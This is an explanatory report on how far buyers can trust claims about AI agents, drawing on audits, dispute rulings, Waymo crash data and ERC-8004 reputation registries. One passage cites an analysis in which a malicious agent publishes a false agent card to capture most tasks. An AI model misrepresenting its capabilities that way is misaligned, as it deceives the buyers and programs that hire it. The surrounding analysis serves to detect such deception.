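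| Issuer and accreditation | The certifier has accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 | This accreditation doesn't cover its work on other standards |
| Period covered | The SOC 2 auditor examined January to June | The report says nothing about controls since July |
| Exceptions | The SOC 2 report leaves out the model's developer and lists 2 unapproved software changes among 25 | Nobody examined the company behind the agent's main component, and staff sometimes bypassed the approval rule |

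An auditor can give a favourable overall opinion and still list controls that failed, so the exceptions deserve more attention than they usually get. If the auditor drew the 25 changes at random, the 95% interval for the share of unapproved changes is about 2% to 25%. If the true share were near 25%, the operator could not be confident which version of the agent was running on a given day.

The version matters most for AI agents, because an operator can replace the model inside its agent overnight, and a quarterly test may be almost three months old when a buyer reads it. The shop should ask which release and model were in use on the date of the last test, and compare them with the ones it will get.

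It can be hard to tell from an announcement what a certificate covers. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced an AIUC-1 certification and named both AIUC and the auditor, Schellman. It called the certified product its "Field Agents", so a buyer would still have to find out which release was certified. It also wrote that the certification validates that the agents "operate safely in the high-stakes engagement environments" of its customers. The risks that Schellman lists for AIUC-1 do not include missing an error in a client's accounts, though an accountant could easily take Fieldguide's statement to mean that the agents do accurate audit work.

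It can also be unclear who issued a certificate. Fieldguide says that AIUC certified it and Schellman conducted the certification, while BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the certification through a different company. The shop should find out who made the final decision, who would withdraw the certificate if the agent failed a later test, and who checks the auditor's competence.

### New York's hiring audits

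The best evidence on how compliance records for AI fail in practice comes from New York City. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. These audits measure fairness rather than how well a tool picks good workers, but most of their problems could also affect an audit of accuracy.

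The main statistic is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratios but sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer might have no such tool, have decided that the law doesn't apply, or have an audit that it chose not to post. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how many of the employers that didn't show compliance were in breach.

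The published audits may also be unusually favourable, because employers with poor results have a reason not to post them. In the *Null Compliance* reports, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger set of 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because audit reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios on average, so many audits will include a low ratio even if only 4% of ratios are low.

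The more serious problem was the data. Of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 75% used records from real hiring and 16% used test data; the source was unclear in the rest. Some test data came from a random number generator. Random scores don't differ systematically between groups, so a large audit based on them will find almost no bias, even if the tool is biased against some groups of real candidates.

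Audits with real data had problems too. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit containing few or none of its own decisions. An operator could create the same problem by averaging the refund agent's accuracy across all its customers, including shops with much easier requests.

In 83% of the audits, some candidates' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates for each group. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and the race or sex of *x* other applicants is unknown, the group's rate could be anywhere from *s*/(*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). In the example above, with 20 applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 33% to 50%, and their impact ratio from 0.67 to 1 if the men's rate stayed the same.

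This method assigns all the missing applicants to each group in turn, which is an extreme assumption. On that assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of characteristics as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

The audits also often left out basic facts. Although the law requires the date when the employer first used the tool, 86% of them omitted it, and 62% did not identify the job. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a change between two years' results reflected a change in the tool. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

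The rules allowed many of these weaknesses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Enforcement did not make up for the gaps either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review. The city's enforcement agency had checked 32 posted audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential issues in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

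### Allegations about SOC 2 reports

A buyer also needs to know that the work behind a report was done. In early 2026, an anonymous group describing itself as former customers of Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, accused the company of fabricating audit reports for hundreds of clients. The group alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Inc. quotes their claim that becoming compliant through Delve meant just "clicking through a bunch of pre-populated forms and accepting everything". The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator quietly dropped the company.

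Similar wording in different companies' SOC 2 reports would not by itself prove fabrication, because auditors work from templates and small software companies often use the same cloud services and controls. Identical test results for companies with different systems would be harder to explain. A shop that doubts a report can ask the accounting firm that signed it what the firm tested.

### How much outside checking the rules require

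New York required an independent auditor, but rules on general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) usually require less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the European Union and 19 countries that influence AI policy but have no leading developer of their own. It found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, of which 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions count in both groups because they let a company choose.

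Only six of the 136 provisions were in binding law, and two of those required a model's developer to evaluate it, one in the EU AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. Most provisions that called for safety testing did not specify a benchmark, a pass mark or what would count as failure. A company could therefore honestly comply with a requirement to test its model and still reveal very little about how well the model works.

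The survey counts provisions, so it doesn't show how many companies had an outside check. It also excludes the United States and China, where most of the leading models come from. Where the rules called for independent checks, the requirement often came from finance or data protection. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A certificate from such a review would help a bank worried about a data leak, but it wouldn't help the shop judge refund decisions.

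### When a compliance record is informative

A buyer can learn more from a breach than from a clean record. Suppose half of all operators make accurate claims about their agents and the other half exaggerate, and that 90% of the accurate operators have clean compliance records, compared with 80% of the exaggerators. A clean record then raises the probability that an operator's claims are accurate from 50% to only 53%, because most exaggerators have one too. A breach lowers it to 33%.

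How much a breach matters depends on what it involved. The FTC's order against Workado concerned the advertised accuracy of its product, so it is directly relevant to the company's other accuracy claims, while a late filing would hardly matter. A clean record is even weaker evidence where nobody looks hard for breaches. For example, an employer that passed New York City's review learned little about whether its audit met the law.

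Compliance records can also help establish whether an operator could support a performance claim. To calculate that the agent decided 95% of June's requests correctly, the operator needs a complete record of the requests and decisions, and needs to know which version made each decision. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists logs of an AI system's actions and outputs among the standard's controls, and a SOC 2 auditor can test whether staff recorded and approved software changes.

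Suppose the operator replaced the agent's model in the middle of June, and each version decided 1,000 requests that month. The old one got 97% right and the new one got 93% right. The monthly figure is 95%, but the shop would be buying the version that scored 93%. An operator with good change records could give the shop the right figure, while one without them might not know that the agent had become worse.

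## What do disputes, complaints and accident claims reveal?

The refund operator's records can show how many requests the agent decided, but not which decisions were wrong. Customers supply some of that information when they dispute a decision. They have no reason to make the operator look good, and their cases come from the agent's real work. But most errors never lead to a dispute, and how many do depends on how easy it is to complain as well as how good the agent is.

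### From an error to an upheld dispute

Suppose the refund agent decides 100,000 requests in a year and gets 95% right, so it makes 5,000 errors. An error is recorded as an upheld dispute only if the customer notices it, complains, persists after a first refusal and wins. A rival agent decides the same number of requests but gets only 88% right, so it makes 12,000 errors, but its operator hides the complaint form and takes weeks to reply.

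| Stage | Better agent | Worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes an error | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| The customer notices | 2,000 (40%) | 4,800 (40%) |
| The customer complains | 1,000 (50%) | 1,200 (25%) |
| The customer persists after a refusal | 500 (50%) | 240 (20%) |
| The customer wins | 250 (50%) | 120 (50%) |

One in 20 of the better agent's errors becomes an upheld dispute, compared with one in 100 of the worse agent's. The worse agent therefore has fewer than half as many upheld disputes, even though it makes 2.4 times as many errors. A shop that chose the agent with fewer upheld disputes would buy the worse one.

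If *N* is the number of decisions, *e* the error rate and *c* the share of errors that end as upheld disputes, the number of upheld disputes is

*R* = *N* × *e* × *c*

The shop needs both *N* and *c* to calculate the error rate from upheld disputes. *N* is the exposure, the number of decisions in which the agent could have gone wrong, and the operator can count it. *c*, the share of errors that lead to an upheld dispute, is much harder to find because it depends on how easily customers can spot an error and complain, and on who rules on the complaint. If the shop assumed that *c* was one in 20 for both agents, it would put the worse agent's error rate at 2.4% instead of 12%.

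Customers don't dispute refunds they didn't deserve, so an operator could cut its disputes to almost nothing by having the agent approve nearly every request, at the shop's expense.

Upheld disputes set a minimum for the number of errors, provided the rulings are right. If 250 disputes are upheld in 100,000 decisions, the agent was wrong at least 0.25% of the time. That would refute a claim of 99.9% accuracy, which allows only 100 errors, but it is far too low to test a claim of 95%.

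Health insurance in the United States shows how few people get past the first stages. In 2024, insurers on the Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplaces denied about 85 million in-network claims. Patients appealed fewer than 263,000, less than 1%, according to figures that Likelier quotes from KFF, a health policy research organisation. The insurers rule on these appeals themselves, and they upheld 66% of the denials that patients appealed. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that patients then requested an external review at least 5,881 times, or for 4% of the denials upheld on internal appeal.

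The insurers therefore reversed roughly 89,000 denials, about 0.1% of the total and 34% of those appealed. An insurer that cites the 0.1% as its error rate is probably understating it, because many patients with a good case never appealed. The 34% a critic might cite is probably too high, since the patients who did appeal were likely to have better cases than average.

People complain more readily in other markets. Consumer Scotland reports that consumers usually take action when a purchase causes them harm, though in about half of these cases they get no money back or less than they asked for. Its figures come from a survey, so they leave out errors that nobody noticed. People with limiting health conditions were more likely to suffer harm and less likely to seek redress. If the refund agent makes more mistakes with customers who struggle to explain themselves in writing, those mistakes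 might not show up in dispute records.

### Which disputes reach a ruling

The cases that reach a ruling are unusual, although rulings seem like better evidence than complaints because somebody has weighed both sides. Priest and Klein (1984) gave the classic explanation of why these cases are unusual in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) sets out and assesses that explanation.

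In Priest and Klein's model, each dispute has a position on a line that measures how far the defendant's conduct was from the legal standard. In a dispute over a returned coat, the line might measure how worn the coat was. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the position of the case with some error. They go to trial if

*P* − *D* > (*C* − *S*)/*J*

where *P* is the claimant's estimate of the claimant's chance of winning, *D* is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, *C* and *S* are the two sides' combined costs of a trial and of a settlement, and *J* is the sum at stake. If $1,000 is at stake and a trial costs the two sides $200 more than settling, they go to trial only if their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

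Suppose the claimant thinks the case lies exactly on the standard, which gives a 50% chance of winning. The defendant reads the facts as one standard deviation less favourable to the claimant and puts that chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If the claimant instead reads the facts as two standard deviations on the losing side, the same disagreement gives estimates of about 2% and 0.1%, and they settle.

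Close cases are therefore more likely to go to trial than clear ones. As both sides get better at predicting the outcome, the cases that remain cluster around the standard, and claimants win about half of them, whatever share of all disputes had merit, provided both sides have the same amount at stake. A careless refund operator and a careful one could each lose half of the cases that reach a ruling, because the careless operator would have settled its many clear errors.

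Shavell (1996) gave the main reply to the 50% prediction in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*. Using another common model of litigation, he showed that claimants could win any share of the cases that go to trial, whatever share of the settled cases they would have won. Gelbach (2016) found that Shavell's result also holds in a generalised version of Priest and Klein's model.

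In the model Shavell used, one side knows more than the other. A refund operator with the agent's full logs can often tell whether a complaint is justified. It will tend to settle the complaints it expects to lose and fight the rest, so the rulings will make its decisions look better than they were.

Medical malpractice claims provide direct evidence of this pattern. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. With 100 claims of each kind, 33 would go to trial, and 10 of those would involve an error. Someone who looked only at the tr records would conclude that about 30% of claims involved an error, when 50% did.

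The bias can also go in the opposite direction. For part of the thirteenth century, English judges took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the unsettled cases and 37% in the settled ones. But a study of injury cases in New York City found almost no difference in value between settlements and trial awards. No standard correction exists for turning an operator's record in court into an error rate.

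Rulings still carry some information. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argue that selection is only partial, so changes in the win rate can reflect real changes in the law or in the cases. The later article discusses a test in which researchers expected workers to bring weaker discrimination cases during recessions, when new jobs were scarce, and the workers' win rate fell as predicted. Similarly, if upheld disputes against the refund agent doubled in the month after an update, while the number of requests and the complaints procedure stayed the same, the shop would have good reason to suspect the update. Comparisons between two operators with different procedures are much less reliable.

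### One ruling against a chatbot

A single ruling can settle who is responsible for an AI system's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. But the chatbot linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel.

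Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. As Business Law Today points out, this was not a court decision, but it is still a useful reminder that companies are responsible for their AI tools.

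The ruling establishes that Air Canada's chatbot gave one customer wrong information and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. An Air Canada representative had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. But the tribunal had no evidence about how many people had asked the same question or received the same answer, and Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it was. The ruling therefore can't be used to estimate how often the chatbot gave wrong answers.

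The result also depended on how the airline handled the case. It relied on terms in its contract with passengers but did not give the tribunal a copy, and the tribunal rejected that defence. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. With better preparation, the airline might have paid less or won, even if the chatbot had given the same answer.

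Moffatt first applied for the refund in November 2022 and received the decision in February 2024. Few customers would pursue C$812 for 15 months without a lawyer. If Air Canada had paid when Moffatt first complained, there would have been no ruling and probably no public record of the error.

### Driverless cars

Accident claims against driverless cars avoid many of these problems. The operator can count the miles, so the exposure is known. A dented car or an injured pedestrian is hard to overlook, and the victim usually has enough money at stake to make a claim. Insurers and courts, not the operator alone, decide whether to pay. Human drivers on the same streets also provide a comparison.

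Waymo, which runs a large driverless taxi service in the United States, and the reinsurer Swiss Re used liability claims to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. A liability claim is a demand for compensation from someone who blames the insured driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises their studies. The first covered 3.8 million driverless miles and used a human benchmark adjusted by zip code. The second covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among human drivers overall.

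A fleet of new taxis might do better than the average driver just because its cars have modern safety equipment. The second study therefore also compared Waymo's cars with recent human-driven cars, which were models from 2018 to 2021 with features such as automatic emergency braking (Waymo, 2024). Waymo's cars still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims, so newer equipment explains very little of the difference.

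Waymo helped produce the study and had an interest in the result. Swiss Re's involvement is a partial safeguard, since a reinsurer that underestimates accidents loses money, though it may also want to sell cover to driverless fleets. Liability claims also mainly reflect collisions that were the driver's fault, so they can miss a car that drives badly and gets hit by someone else.

The driver behind may well be liable for a rear-end collision even if the car in front had no reason to stop. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites research in which 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the state between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. After several such collisions, the federal road safety regulator investigated whether cars from Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, were braking hard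 without good reason, and Cruise issued a software recall.

Other comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. In an independent study of roughly 50 million Waymo miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). In its own analysis of more than 270 million miles through June 2026, Waymo found 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

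| Comparison | Waymo miles | What it counted | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police | 55% |
| | | Crashes with a reported injury | 80% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 2024 | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% |
| | | Bodily injury claims | 92% |
| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | Crashes | 68% |
| Waymo, 2026 | More than 270 million | Crashes causing injury | 82% |
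| | | Crashes causing serious injury or worse | 95% |
| | | Pedestrian crashes causing injury | 93% |

The independent figure of 68% is lower than Waymo's 82%, but the two analyses cover different periods and count different things, so the gap doesn't show that Waymo exaggerated. The police data also show a larger reduction in crashes with injuries than in crashes in general.

The IIHS rate implies that Waymo had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203. If the human rate is exact, chance variation in the 64 crashes puts the reduction between about 60% and 76%. So Waymo's advantage is far too large to be luck, and it appears in data from the police, insurers and an outside research institute.

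Small early samples were much less informative. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes of all kinds in San Francisco and found 14.1 per million miles for Waymo and 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Waymo's rate came from only about 14 crashes over about a million miles, so the difference could easily have been chance.

Cruise's driverless cars had about 60 crashes per million miles in the same comparison. The crash rates of two companies with similar services in the same city differed by a factor of four, so Waymo's record is poor evidence for the safety of another company's cars.

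### What a low crash rate can miss

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited the Burlingame incident and another in which a Waymo had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as it had done after similar incidents in May.

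Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The incidents therefore added nothing to its crash rate, although a car among construction workers or in front of a police roadblock could easily kill someone. A regulator also has to consider dangerous errors that, by luck, did not cause a crash.

An average can also hide a problem that affects only a small part of the work. Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Suppose freeways accounted for 5% of Waymo's miles and its cars had three times as many injury crashes per mile there as on other roads. If its record on other roads matched the 82% reduction, the reduction across all roads would still be about 80%. Results can also vary between cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68%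 Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception to the IIHS average.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles because Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. But Waymo drove more than a third of the 270 million miles in the first half of 2026, having reported 170.7 million by the end of 2025. Separate rates for each major software release would show whether the cars were getting safer. Reimer also pointed out that remote staff can help when a car has trouble, so the record measures the whole service and not the software alone.

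Investigating a single accident can reveal a fault that an accident rate could not. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the California State Assembly, investigators found that tiny rounding errors could make the software register the car as being in the wrong place and shut down, and that the car had crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles. The investigation explained what went wrong in this crash but could not show how often the company's cars made other kinds of mistake.

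Investigators also need complete evidence. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a human driver knocked the person into its path. California revoked Cruise's permit amid claims that the company had paused the video of the crash before the dragging.

### California's disengagement reports

For years, the best-known public figures on driverless cars came from the companies' own counts. From 2014, California required companies testing these cars to report each year how many miles they drove and how often the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. These takeovers are called disengagements, and the reports made it easy to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

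The ranking would have been misleading. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in the centre of San Francisco. A cautious safety driver takes over sooner than a relaxed one, so a company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer, which would make testing more dangerous. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) states that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out driving under a deployment permit, which allows a commercial service, and so excluded most of the trips that matter to the public.

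California abolished the requirement in April 2026. The replacement, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), will take effect in stages. Companies will have to report:

- crashes and total miles, for both testing and commercial service
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it
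- system failures that stop the car from driving reliably
- hard braking during tests on roads with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour, if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more

The companies still collect these figures themselves, but the new events depend less on a safety driver's judgement. A car's sensors can measure its braking, and an outsider with access to the logs can repeat the calculation. The mileage totals will let the state calculate rates for commercial services as well as for tests.

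The immobilisation reports fill a particularly large gap because, according to the Assembly's paper, the DMV had until now learned of stalled cars only from the news and social media. San Francisco's transport authority warned in 2023 that emergency calls probably captured only a fraction of unplanned stops, because most reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around, and many witnesses wouldn't think to call. Even a complete count will need interpretation, since activists immobilised some cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

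Police officers provide a source that the companies don't control. Since January 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer, which must forward it to the DMV. These notices record only what an officer happened to see, so they have the same weakness as complaints about refunds.

### AI incident databases

Most AI systems have nothing like a mileage total. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather accounts of harm involving AI, mostly from news stories and submitted reports. They cover many kinds of system but generally don't record how often each one worked without trouble. Their entries also depend on what journalists find interesting, so a chatbot that insults a celebrity is more likely to be included than one that miscalculates a thousand small refunds.

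Without mileage figures, crash counts can't show where roads are most dangerous for autonomous vehicles. Companies have reported 1,352 autonomous vehicle crashes in California to the federal regulator since 2021, compared with 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, but they have also done much of their driving in California.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. Suppose a database lists 20 incidents involving one refund agent and four involving another. If the first has decided 10 million requests and the second 200,000, the first has two reported incidents per million decisions and the second has 20. Even these rates are comparable only if people are equally likely to report both agents' failures, but people are more likely to report a famous company's. An agent with no entries may work very well or just have few users.

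An incident database is more useful for finding out how systems fail than how often they fail. If the shop reads about an agent that invented a clause in a returns policy, it can ask the laboratory to test requests that might provoke the same error. The laboratory can then count how often the refund agent makes that error in a known number of attempts.

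## Can agent registries and reputation scores be relied on?

Unlike an incident database, which collects only failures, a reputation registry also collects praise, through ratings from customers and other software. Programs can read the scores before choosing which agent to hire. The shop's purchasing software might look up several refund agents, compare their scores and pay one of them without asking anybody. It would first find each operator's own description of its agent.

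### How agents advertise their skills

Many agents communicate through Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). An operator that uses it publishes an agent card, a small machine-readable file at a standard web address that lists the agent's skills and how other programs can reach it. The refund operator writes its own card, so a figure of 95% accuracy there would be the same unverified claim as the one in its sales brochure.

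A malicious agent could use a false card to capture most of the available tasks without faking its identity, according to a Trustwave SpiderLabs security analysis cited by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *AgentDID*. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) also complain in *TessIndex* that capability claims in agent registries are often self-declared, though they are building a competing registry.

ERC-8004 is an attempt to add evidence to these descriptions. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) first proposed it as an extension of A2A. It uses blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly so that no single company can delete or rewrite an entry. It went live on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, in January 2026, and has separate registries for identity, reputation and validation.

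An operator registers an agent by sending a transaction to the identity registry, which issues a numbered token for the agent and links it to a registration file with the agent's name, description and service addresses. The operator can leave the link empty and add the file later. According to a draft Ethereum specification, the system can prove that a file belongs to a particular agent, but it cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work.

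The token identifies an entry in the registry, not a particular piece of software. Its owner can sell it, and the past ratings go with it. The operator can also replace the model inside the agent. An AI developer pointed out in an Ethereum forum thread, *ERC-8004*, that the model is not part of the agent's signed identity.

After a job, the customer can send the reputation registry a rating made up of a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime" or "quality". The customer can also link to a file with more details. Customers can revoke a rating, though the record stays visible, and anybody can attach a reply. Early drafts required the agent to authorise each customer's feedback, so an operator could have avoided bad ratings by withholding permission. The contracts now in use let any account rate any agent except one it owns or operates.

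Under the draft, the operator gives a validator the inputs and outputs of a job. The validator checks the work, perhaps by running the job again, and records a result from 0 to 100 in the validation registry. The registry could hold evidence from outside checkers, but the operator picks both the job and the validator, much as Gujarat's factories picked their pollution auditors.

### What the registries contain

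For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch until 13 May 2026. They also collected the linked files, transaction fees and related payments. They could not study the validation registry, because nobody had yet launched it on these blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
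|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
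| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders, so a registry's agent count is a poor guide to how many agents are for hire. Even honest ratings are hard to interpret because the registry does not define a scale. One customer may enter 4 to mean four stars out of five, and another may enter 100 to mean full marks. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those recorded an agent's revenue. For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, their average scores on the two chains had almost no correlation (0.05).

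Very few ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Xiong and colleagues looked in the linked files for a payment record or a reference to a specific task. In their main analysis, they found neither in 95.4% of ratings on Ethereum, 100% on BNB Smart Chain and 98.7% on Base. A count in their appendix gives higher figures for Ethereum (98.7%) and Base (99.3%).

Reviewers might have used an agent without attaching proof, so the researchers also checked payment histories on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment used by x402, a system for payments between programs, and they left 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may still have used the agents they rated, since they could have paid from another account or used a free service, but a buyer can't tell which ones did.

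#### One rating can be enough

The registry can return a plain average, which is easy to change when an agent has few ratings. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of perfect 100s needed to bring the average up to 90 is

*n*(90 − *m*)/10

Xiong and colleagues found that, on all three blockchains they studied, a single top rating would lift the median rated agent over a trust threshold of 90. Rated agents had an average of two to seven ratings, depending on the blockchain. An agent with a single rating of 80, or with four ratings that average 87.5, needs only one top rating to reach 90.

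A longer record protects against manipulation less than it should. An agent with 500 ratings averaging 80 would need another 500 perfect scores to raise its average to 90, which would cost about $1.35 in fees on Base. The registry also accepts numbers far above 100, so a single rating of 5,090 would have the same effect. A rival could lower an agent's average with a large negative number. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would cut its average to zero.

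The threshold of 90 is the researchers' example, and they did not measure whether anyone had lost money by relying on a manipulated score. The sums are still small. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received about $0.70. Buyers' software can ignore impossible values and count only reviewers it trusts, as the specification recommends, but someone first has to work out which reviewers to trust.

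#### How the study flagged reviewers

One person can open any number of blockchain accounts and rate the same agent from each. Researchers call these false identities Sybils. A new account usually needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing where each reviewer's first money came from. They identified the account that sent it, then the account that had first funded that one, and so on back to the origin. They grouped reviewers with the same origin, even if the reviewers were active on different blockchains.

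Shared funding is suspicious, but it can have innocent explanations. A cryptocurrency exchange may send money to thousands of unrelated customers from one account, and the study does not describe excluding exchanges. A company that helps people set up accounts could produce the same pattern, as could an honest monitoring service that uses several accounts to check whether agents are online. The study gives no false-positive rate. It also excludes first funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), so it can miss coordinated reviewers. The percentages in the table therefore measure shared funding, and nobody knows how many of the flagged reviewers were working together.

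In some cases, the reviewers' behaviour provides better evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 reviewers who left 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the blockchain's total, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, the pattern of ratings is hard to attribute to independent customers. One operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten scores of 100 to ten agents, and all but one of the accounts then became inactive.

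Some of this activity lowered agents' scores. On Ethereum, removing flagged ratings typically reduced the scores of agents that had other ratings, but on BNB Smart Chain it raised them. The scores of 70 may have come from automated checks or filler, but the records don't show why they were given.

### Signed credentials

An operator could instead show the buyer a credential, a digital statement that its issuer has signed with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true.

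Xu and colleagues give an example credential for an agent that scored 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tests for AI agents. The credential includes the benchmark's version, four component scores, a link to the full report and a hash of the dataset. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code.

Before signing, the issuer is supposed to confirm who controls the agent, send test requests to its tools and run the benchmark. It also checks the underlying model by looking for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's text. When the agent later meets a potential customer, it presents the credential and signs a random number the customer has just sent. This stops an impostor from reusing a copied credential, because only the real agent has the private key.

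The security proof assumes that issuers do their work correctly. An issuer could invent the example score of 0.785 and still produce a valid signature, so the customer has to decide which issuers to trust. Issuers face the same conflicts of interest as other testers. The score is also an average of results ranging from 0.68 for using an operating system to 0.89 for lateral thinking, so a shop would learn little from it about refund decisions.

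Because credentials go out of date, Xu and colleagues add a short test at the time of use. The customer might ask the agent to summarise a text, look up today's date and compute a hash before a deadline. An agent that passes is online and can use those tools, but it could still make bad decisions about refunds.

### Proving that a model produced a score

Stronger methods could reduce the need to trust an issuer. The ERC-8004 validation registry is meant to accept two of them.

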